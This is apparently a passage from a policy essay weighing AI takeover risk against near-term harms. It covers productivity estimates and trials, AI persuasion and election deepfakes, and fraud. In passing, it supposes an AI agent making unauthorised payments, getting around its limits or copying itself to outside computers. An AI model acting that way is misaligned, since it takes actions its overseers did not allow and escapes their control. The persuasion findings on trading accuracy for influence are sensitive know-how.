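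Work on present systems may also build skills for later ones. Kasirzadeh gives the example of interpretability. Researchers who wanted to explain AI decisions that affected people's lives built models whose reasoning others could follow, and researchers worried about existential risk now study the inner workings of much larger models. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of AI policy in Africa, similarly argues that weak government protection against the risks of today's AI can increase longer-term, structural risks. A regulator with no one able to audit a credit-scoring program is unlikely to cope with an AI agent that runs a bank's lending business.

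If the problems are so closely connected, researchers on each side should benefit from talking to the other, but they seldom do. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

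*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to rate how far 3,555 papers on AI ethics or AI safety engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers made a serious attempt to connect the fields, and 32 attacked the other side. The 95.4% figure probably exaggerates the hostility, since a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to discuss the other field's priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share concerns, including a lack of transparency, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. They don't want the fields to merge, because separate groups may notice different problems.

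### The "missing quadrant"

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a related position without relying on superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, they announce a new research organisation called STABL and sort opinions on a chart with two axes. The axes are how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

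According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies take the technology seriously but not the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, and they see slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. Others understand the obstacles well but don't take the technology seriously, and they use the obstacles to protect existing jobs and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues say that too few people do work that takes both seriously.

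Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years, whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptic's point, then ask how regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe. They think slowing AI can provide "valuable time", but that preserving the status quo should not become a goal in itself, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example.

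Their main defence against AI's dangers is resilience, a society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it. They call it "the most neglected component" of current efforts. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week is better prepared for a criminal's cyberattack, a faulty update or a rogue AI agent, without its managers having to predict which will happen. Resilience therefore appeals to people who disagree about takeover. But it helps least against takeover itself, because by definition people don't recover from one.

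Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This is evidence that AI could not fully automate research at the time, but it is consistent with Amodei's report that AI has already made research much faster, since an assistant can save researchers a lot of time before it can replace them.

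Kapoor and colleagues disagree more deeply with Kulveit's team about slow-moving institutions, which Kapoor's team treats as a source of stability. Kulveit's team argues that competition gradually removes the checks that slow institutions down, as it did with the insurers' human checkers. Both could be right about different sectors, since an insurer has competitors that can offer the same customers faster approvals, while a drug regulator does not. The reforms that STABL favours would also have to remove delays that only waste time while keeping those that let people notice and correct mistakes.

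### Measures that serve both aims

If the risks are linked, some policies should help with both. *Bridging the gap* recommends what lawyers call "incompletely theorized agreements" for AI policy, in which people support the same rule for different reasons.

Incident reporting would require companies to tell a regulator when an AI system causes serious harm or gets around its limits. If a bank's AI agent made unauthorised payments, the report would help the regulator protect customers and help safety researchers see how the agent behaved. It would do both only if the bank had to report the agent's behaviour as well as the money involved. Kasirzadeh proposes a larger system of this kind, in which separate bodies monitor their own sectors and share what they find, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI.

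**Outside testing** links near-term harms and loss of control because people testing for either need access that companies may refuse. AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation, while evaluators invited by Anthropic look for signs of dangerous behaviour. A legal right of access could help both groups, though they would still run different tests and might compete for the same funds.

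Security keeps criminals and propagandists from stealing a model and stripping out its safeguards, and some of the same barriers make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. But developers can use security as an excuse for secrecy, which would hinder outside testing. Security also offers less protection if highly capable models remain widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

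Mollick's proposal to favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them might be a fourth. He made it to protect jobs, but on Kulveit's account it would also preserve people's influence, because employers and governments would still need them.

### Where the aims conflict

Other measures help with a near-term problem and may weaken human control:

| Measure | Near-term benefit | Possible cost to human control |
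|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption of AI | Higher output, better services | People hand over more decisions |
| State incomes paid from taxes on AI | A fairer share of the gains | Citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them |
| State control of online content | Fewer falsehoods | Governments gain power over what people learn |

Kulveit and colleagues describe the last two conflicts as shifting the burden. A government that corrects the economy or the culture gains power, so people depend more on it to keep serving their interests.

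Faster adoption of AI is the hardest near-term goal to reconcile with preventing loss of control. Pacing new models while encouraging firms to use existing ones would help against a sudden takeover by a more capable AI, but much less against gradual disempowerment, which begins when people adopt AI that already works. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets and taxing the revenue it generates. They admit that such rules will often sacrifice value, and that companies will try harder to evade the rules that sacrifice more. A country that acted alone might also fall behind others whose citizens had less control. They therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

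### Dividing a limited budget

Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. His rule, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He recalls that managers overruled the engineers who warned that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*, and seven people died.

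This is a good argument against ignoring takeover, but it doesn't establish how much a leader should spend on it. Price accepts that time and money are finite and recommends a coordinated approach to avoid inefficient specialisation. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give accumulative risks as much attention as decisive ones. Neither explains how to choose between two useful projects when a ministry can afford only one.

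Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 2% chance of takeover. It estimates that a campaign against misinformation would cut this to 1.9% by improving the country's response to emergencies, while research on containing AI agents would cut it to 1.5% for the same price. Misinformation and takeover are linked in this example, but choosing the campaign over the research would leave the risk of takeover 0.4 percentage points higher. The ministry still has to decide whether preventing fraud and confusion justifies that extra risk.

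The answer also depends on how soon a takeover might happen. Rebuilding trust in public institutions may take a decade or more, so it could do little about a takeover two years away. Better security could help within months. If people are more likely to lose control gradually over several decades, the slower work on jobs, institutions and public knowledge becomes much more valuable.

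## How much productivity is at stake

People who see underuse as the bigger problem say that society loses a great deal when firms, hospitals and schools hold back from AI. Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to American productivity over ten years range from under 1% to about 20%. The largest source of disagreement is how much work firms will find worth handing to AI. Fear of an AI takeover probably has little effect on what firms decide.

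### From single tasks to a whole economy

Economists estimate AI's effect on productivity from the tasks it could help with, such as answering a complaint or drafting a contract. They multiply the share of the economy's work that AI could affect by the share of that work firms hand to AI, and then by the average cost saving. The method relies on Hulten's theorem that a saving in one activity raises national productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. If a country spends 2% of its income on paperwork and a tool halves that cost, productivity rises by about 1%.

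Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). By his figures, AI could affect tasks worth $19.90 of every $100 the American economy produces. Labour accounts for 57% of their cost, or $11.34. He assumed that firms would profit from automating only about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves $2.61. A saving of 27% on that comes to 70 cents, so after a decade the economy would produce about 0.7% more from the same inputs. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.55%, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes, because some of the tasks are hard for AI to learn.

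In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the economist Merali (2025) used the same formula and reached about 20%. He kept the 19.9% and the 57% but assumed that firms would automate every task AI can affect, because running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage. He also replaced the 27% saving with a 175% boost, an average for the decade that he projected from his own trial. In that trial, AI raised workers' earnings per minute by 81%, before bonuses, and each year of progress in AI models cut task time by another 8%. He extended that trend five years ahead.

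Entering 175% as though it were a saving causes a problem. On $11.34 of labour it comes to $19.86, which is more than the labour cost in the first place. The sum works only if people spend as long on these tasks as before, produce 2.75 times as much, and find the extra output just as valuable. A manager who needs the same number of reports as last year saves 64% of the time instead, because 1 − 1/2.75 = 0.64. Changing one input at a time leads from the high estimate to the low one:

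| Version of the sum | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Merali's estimate | 19.9% |
| With the boost entered as a 64% saving | 7.2% |
| And firms automating 23% of the tasks, not all | 1.7% |
| And a saving of 27% per task, not 64% | 0.7% |

The assumption about adoption matters most, since using Acemoglu's 23% instead of Merali's 100% alone divides the result by more than four. Both figures are poorly supported. Acemoglu's comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg and colleagues, 2024), which examined computer vision, so it is only a rough guide to chatbots and agents. Merali's leaves out the cost of fitting AI into a business. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, which has since been updated, Acemoglu said in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected but that firms were still slow to adopt them in production.

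Anthropic made another high estimate, that AI would raise output per hour by 1.8% a year, or almost 20% over a decade. The equivalent for labor and capital combined is 1.1% a year. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Claude put the average time saving at 80%. Anthropic assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years, and it could not count the time people spend checking Claude's work after the conversation ends.

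The US economy is about $30 trillion, so 0.7% is roughly $210 billion a year and 7.2% is over $2 trillion. Both sums leave out new products and scientific discoveries, which could be worth more than any savings on existing tasks. But these gains count as a loss from underuse only when people give them up for poor reasons.

### What trials of workers found

Merali's trial is among the largest. He gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, and assigned each person either one of 13 AI models or no AI. Experts in each field graded the work. People with AI worked faster, and their grades rose by 18%. The gains were much smaller on tasks that required several steps in other software. However, participants only had a simple chatbot, so agents might do better.

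One of Merali's results suggests that people lose some of AI's value by using it badly. On analytical tasks, people without AI scored 3.5 out of 7 on average, and people with AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had. The best models scored between 5 and 6 on their own. People improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. An employer who bought a better model would have gained speed but no quality, unless staff also learned when not to edit its work.

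Programmers provide the longest series of measurements, thanks to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In its first trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR decided at random whether each developer could use AI on each task. It has since repeated the trial and tried other methods:

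| Period | What METR compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | AI with no AI, 16 developers | 19% more time with AI |
| From August 2025 | AI with no AI, 10 of the same developers | 18% less time with AI |
| From August 2025 | AI with no AI, 47 new developers | 4% less time with AI |
| February–April 2026 | Own estimates of 349 technical workers | Three times as fast with AI |
| November 2026 | A newer AI model with an older one | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |

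The 2025 study measured a slowdown among experts working on familiar code with the AI tools of that spring, and its estimate was imprecise (the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%). It doesn't show that AI slows programmers now. METR (2026) thinks they are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but calls its newer data unreliable. The ranges for both later groups include the possibility of no effect.

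For its later trial, METR had trouble recruiting people willing to work without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any job that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true gain is likely to be larger than the measured one.

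Workers' own estimates, by contrast, are probably too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but the chart may hardly matter to the project. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

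The newest trial avoids the recruitment problem by giving everyone AI. Participants in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot on a single task, and nobody worked without AI for comparison, but it suggests that results from early 2025 no longer reflect how much AI can help a skilled programmer.

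### What firms report

AI's gains on individual tasks had barely raised productivity at most firms by the start of 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity at their firm over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of an hour and a half.

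The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them expected 2.25%. The American forecast is about three times Acemoglu's estimate for a decade, although it is for sales per employee and his is for output relative to all inputs.

American finance chiefs were more positive. In a survey by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks, they credited AI with raising labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025 and expected a 3.0% rise in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. Many firms may still have seen no gain, since the average would also be 1.8% if one firm in ten gained 18% and the rest gained nothing. Planned AI investment for 2026 was very uneven, with a median of $35,000 per firm and a mean of $8.3 million.

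These surveys could mean that firms are using AI too little, or that they have adopted it and found it less useful than they hoped. An hour and a half a week suggests shallow use. But the gains may be small even where use is common. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish records in which workers' adoption of chatbots had only small effects on their earnings and hours, despite the large gains in trials.

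### What national statistics add

The US government first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). On 8 December it raised the estimate to 4.9%, the fastest growth since 2020 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

An annual rate shows what would happen if one quarter's pace lasted a year, so it exaggerates short-term changes. Productivity was 2.4% higher than in the same quarter of 2025, only slightly above the average growth of 2.2% a year since 1947. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The period since late 2019 includes several years before ChatGPT existed, and the bureau doesn't estimate how much of the improvement came from AI.

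If every American firm had gained the 3.0% that finance chiefs expected from AI in 2026, AI would account for more than all of the year's productivity growth. Either the firms in that survey gained more than others, or the executives were too optimistic. Economy-wide statistics can't rule out a gain of half a percentage point a year, because ordinary swings in output and hours are larger than that. So AI may already be making a worthwhile contribution to productivity, but the data through September don't yet show the transformation that the high estimates imply.

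### Breast cancer and school mathematics

Some of the benefits at stake hardly appear in productivity figures. The strongest example in medicine is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. The trial randomly assigned them to breast screening by radiologists using AI or to the usual screening, in which two radiologists examined each woman's images without AI.

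In a trial of cancer screening for women, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for those without, and AI did not increase false alarms. In January 2026, ecancer reported that interim results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial has not established that AI reduces deaths, and workload would fall less in clinics where only one radiologist normally reads each image.

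Screening services that waited for these results had good reason to. But if a service knows about the results, can afford the system and still refuses it without good reason, that is underuse, and it could plausibly lead to avoidable deaths.

The results for AI tutors are mixed. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone…* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported on eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led pupils' use of the company's Gemini tutor. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there and enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 60% of the class. Stronger pupils benefited most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between pupils.

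In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service. Pupils made similarly small gains with and without its AI tutor, because they seldom opened it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring…*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to put an average student behind about 64% of the class.

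Google DeepMind has an interest in its own product, and the three trials differ in country, age group and software, so we can't tell from them why the results conflict. One reasonable guess is that the results depend on the teacher's role. A teacher led the lessons in Sierra Leone, whereas pupils in Tennessee could ignore the tutor, and some university students may have relied on AI instead of thinking for themselves. The first trial alone would lead a minister to conclude that schools use AI too little, and the last alone that they use it too much. On this evidence, counting how many pupils have an AI tutor is a bad way to measure underuse in schools.

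### Why gains lag behind what AI can do

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that "exposure is not adoption, adoption is not productivity". Several ordinary obstacles keep each from leading directly to the next.

**Reorganisation.** When AI speeds up parts of a job, the remaining parts limit the gain. In Anthropic's research, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI cut that time by 80%, a programmer would save 18% of the week. Even instant coding would save at most 23%, unless the firm also changed how it plans, tests and approves its products, which takes time and money. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that a firm may gain little from automation, however widely it uses it, when the improvement is marginal or integration costs reduce it. He expects more from AI that lets workers do things they could not do before.

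Merali's participants had used AI before and had at least a year of experience in their fields, yet they still made the best models' drafts worse. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* notes that trials tend to find the largest gains among less experienced workers. Trials also tend to find losses on tasks that AI does badly. Staff need to know which tasks those are, and the list changes with each new model.

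**Unreliable output and checking.** Suppose a lawyer takes an hour to summarise a contract. With AI, she spends five minutes writing instructions and 20 minutes checking the draft, but one draft in four is so poor that she starts again by hand. The redone work adds an average of 15 minutes, for a total of 40. She saves a third of her time, although the software finishes in seconds. A colleague who knows the client well and needs only 30 minutes by hand would average 32.5 minutes with AI and lose time. Something similar may have happened to the experienced developers METR studied in 2025. Anthropic has since started to measure how often Claude succeeds at the tasks people give it, to estimate more accurately how productivity will change.

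Regulation slows the adoption of AI, sometimes for good reasons. Hospitals must follow rules on patient data and medical devices, and banks must be able to justify refusing someone a loan. Uncertainty over liability, which Pagallo and colleagues described in medicine, also slows adoption.

**Distrust.** People may avoid AI because it once gave them a wrong answer, they think they will lose their jobs to it, or they object to the companies that make it. This distrust can persist after the software improves, and people then underuse it.

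### What fear of catastrophe could explain

Huang claims that frightening people away from AI is the greater danger. Of the problems listed above, fear of an AI takeover cannot explain why models make mistakes or why someone has to check them. It is also unlikely to be why firms are slow to redesign their work, since this takes time with any new technology. It might affect skills a little if frightened students avoid technical subjects, but Huang's own examples of this involve predictions of job losses.

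Regulation is a better candidate. Fear of catastrophe is a main reason for the proposals to slow frontier AI. A slowdown would postpone the benefits of new models, but hospitals could still buy existing software. The data and liability rules that do affect hospitals have other purposes.

Merali's figures allow a rough estimate of that cost. With AI, his participants took about 55% as long as they would have without it. A further year of progress would save 8% of that time, or 4.4% of the time needed without AI. On $11.34 of labour in every $100 of output, this comes to 50 cents. If firms used AI for every suitable task, delaying progress by a year would therefore cost about 0.5% of output for each year the delay lasted. At Acemoglu's rate of adoption, it would cost about 0.1%. The loss could be much larger if new models sped up science, or if progress is now faster than in Merali's data.

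Talk of doom could harm everyday use of AI most by creating distrust. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone might not want it in a school or a clinic. Politicians may also respond to general alarm by restricting useful products along with dangerous ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, reports that even Acemoglu, who thinks AI is dangerous, argued that giving in to fear is the worst response right now.

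So far, though, firms do not act as if they are frightened of AI. More than two-thirds of those in Yotzov and colleagues' survey already used it, and 75% of executives expected to use it within three years. Many of METR's programmers refused to work without it. Most firms that reported no gain in productivity had not rejected AI. Both the survey and METR's second trial came before the warnings of September 2026, so they can't rule out a later effect. To show that doom talk causes underuse, researchers would have to find organisations that reject AI they would benefit from, and show that fear of catastrophe was the reason. They could start cheaply by surveying non-users about their reasons.

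### Who gets the gains

Using AI well also means sharing the gains from it. Workers received 52.7% of the output of American business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the year, their hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, while productivity rose 2.4%. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) reported the same gap. AI may have contributed, but the workers' share was falling long before chatbots were introduced.

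The evidence on jobs is similarly incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that AI was about to reduce total employment, but routine clerical jobs were declining and firms wanted relatively more people with technical skills. Large companies expected to cut staff because of AI, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Yotzov and colleagues also cite payroll data showing that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of Americans aged 22–25 fell by 16% relative to other workers.

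Executives in the four countries expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs. This estimate leaves out jobs at new firms and any that higher incomes might create elsewhere. American employees who answered the same question expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, so some of them may not be preparing for cuts that their managers expect.

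## How much harm AI misinformation does

AI has made false content cheaper to produce, and experiments show that chatbots can change people's political opinions. But researchers have found little evidence so far that AI-made falsehoods changed an election result. The clearest losses come from fraud, though it is hard to tell how much of that fraud depends on AI.

Leaders who rank misinformation among the worst short-term risks could have any of four problems in mind. AI lets propagandists produce more falsehoods for the same money, and it may make each falsehood more persuasive. Chatbots also give wrong answers by mistake. And once people know how convincing fakes have become, they may dismiss real evidence too.

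### Cheaper falsehoods

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer who became a critic of the company, says information operations are now "super, super cheap" to run and can reach a quality that was impossible in 2016. She also says in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that the people running them can keep changing a post slightly until a version gets past a platform's moderators.

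In October, OpenAI reported a case that fits her description. Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fake news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The copy was convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish it, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Doing this without AI would have taken several fluent writers.

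The best numbers come from American campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, finds AI-made ones by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for deepfakes (video of people doing or saying things they never did). *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports that the group had found 33 by May 2026 and 164 by early September. By October it had found 220, and campaigns had spent over $137 million on them. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the final spending total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

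Campaigns paid these sums to show the ads, not to make them, and an AI-made ad isn't necessarily false. One ad showed a Republican candidate cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, which many viewers would take as a joke. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they used AI. The project says its count is too low because AI is hard to detect.

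AI companies' safeguards have not made fakes much harder to produce. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, retested image tools shortly before the midterms and found that only one company had improved its protections, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies of AI persuasion appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. For the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and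 compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. The team estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. One month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

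Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person, but this made little difference. Models persuaded best when they produced a lot of checkable claims, and most of the changes that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025, not August 2024) | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
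| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points (newer GPT-4o) |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points | Higher when other training was the same |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 points | Not reported |

The most persuasive set-up made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

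False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not increase persuasion once the team had accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to produce 20 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because a propagandist who wants the most persuasive chatbot has no reason to make it accurate.

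In the *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the United States, the AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

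These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, and about a third of the shift remained more than a month later. Facts and policy arguments again worked better than talk about a candidate's personality. Nature Asia (2025) reports that in all three countries, the models that backed the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the team had told the models to be truthful.

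Both studies probably overstate what AI would do in a real campaign. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Hackenburg's were paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to argue about politics with an AI for that long. Their results also imply that a 200-word message written by AI moved opinion by about seven points without any conversation, which is more than most campaigners would expect from a leaflet. People may change their minds much more easily about a policy they have seldom considered than about whom to vote for.

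The models in these studies are old, so current ones may persuade better. AI is already more persuasive than human experts in text conversations, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

### Mistakes and corrections by chatbots

A chatbot can mislead a voter without anyone intending it. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and Google's AI search summaries on questions such as when and where to vote and who is eligible. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that accuracy was mostly 92–95%, but that answers to questions in Spanish were consistently less accurate than answers in English or Chinese.

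The harm depends partly on how many people ask chatbots about elections. In a Pew survey, 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one practical question, about one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer. The number could be several times higher, because in a survey by political consultants about two in five people had received election details through an AI search summary. A mistake about a polling date could make someone miss the vote, but many mistakes would be trivial. Voters who relied on friends or social media might have been wrong more often, though nobody has compared the two.

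AI can also correct false beliefs. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 with common falsehoods about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, and the chatbots consistently disputed them. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-checker judged over 99% of a sample of the AI's claims true.

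So a model's ability to persuade people with a lot of detail can help or harm, depending on its instructions and accuracy. On this evidence, when a voter asks an ordinary chatbot about a conspiracy theory, it is more likely to correct the theory than confirm it.

Most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even material they had made themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a suspicious video is real may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

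### Doubt about true evidence

Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real as well as fall for fakes.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians can exploit doubt about what is real, a benefit known as the "liar's dividend". Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by a made-up response in which the politician called the story false. The denial raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, but mostly not among those who had seen it on video. It did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

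The result shows that false denials can work, but the team ran these experiments before AI could make convincing video cheaply. If people now trust video no more than text, denials of filmed evidence may work too. Repeating the experiments would test this, and would be one of the more useful studies for a government worried about misinformation to fund.

Other evidence of lost trust is mostly experts' impressions. One expert told NPR (2024) that there had been a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" during that year's elections and that people "just started to give up". Surveys could measure a fall in trust, but could not easily separate AI's contribution from that of politicians and news organisations that people already distrusted.

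### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Many experts expected AI to disrupt elections in 2024, when much of the world voted. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reported that sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections, but concluded that 2024 was not "the AI election". VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024) reported that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found almost no evidence that AI affected the elections it studied in Britain and elsewhere in Europe.

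Politicians did use the technology. In Indonesia, the Golkar party released a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. His former son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency. Hardly any viewers can have believed that Suharto was still alive, and there is no way to know how many votes the video won.

Researchers had little data for judging how AI misinformation affected the 2024 elections. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* notes that four databases of AI election content each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the American vote. A Purdue University team that counted posts by ordinary users had collected just under 500, dating back to 2017. Collections of this size could include a famous deepfake but would miss thousands of lesser-known ones.

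In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes.

The American midterms of November 2026 were a harder test, given the money campaigns spent. Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that the Democrat James Talarico won his Senate race in Texas despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, though experts told CNA that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and less trust.

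Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, so his victory doesn't prove that they had no effect. Republican groups bought most of the AI ads and their party lost heavily, but voters had many other reasons for their choices. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads. The results do rule out an effect large enough to outweigh everything else in an election.

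FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that some of these ads may also be meant to go viral among people who already support the candidate, which can bring in donations and followers. Such an ad could deepen hostility between parties without changing any votes.

### Fraud

Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, more than double the $10.3 billion of 2022, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Criminals can use AI to clone a relative's voice or write thousands of personalized messages. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were deepfakes.

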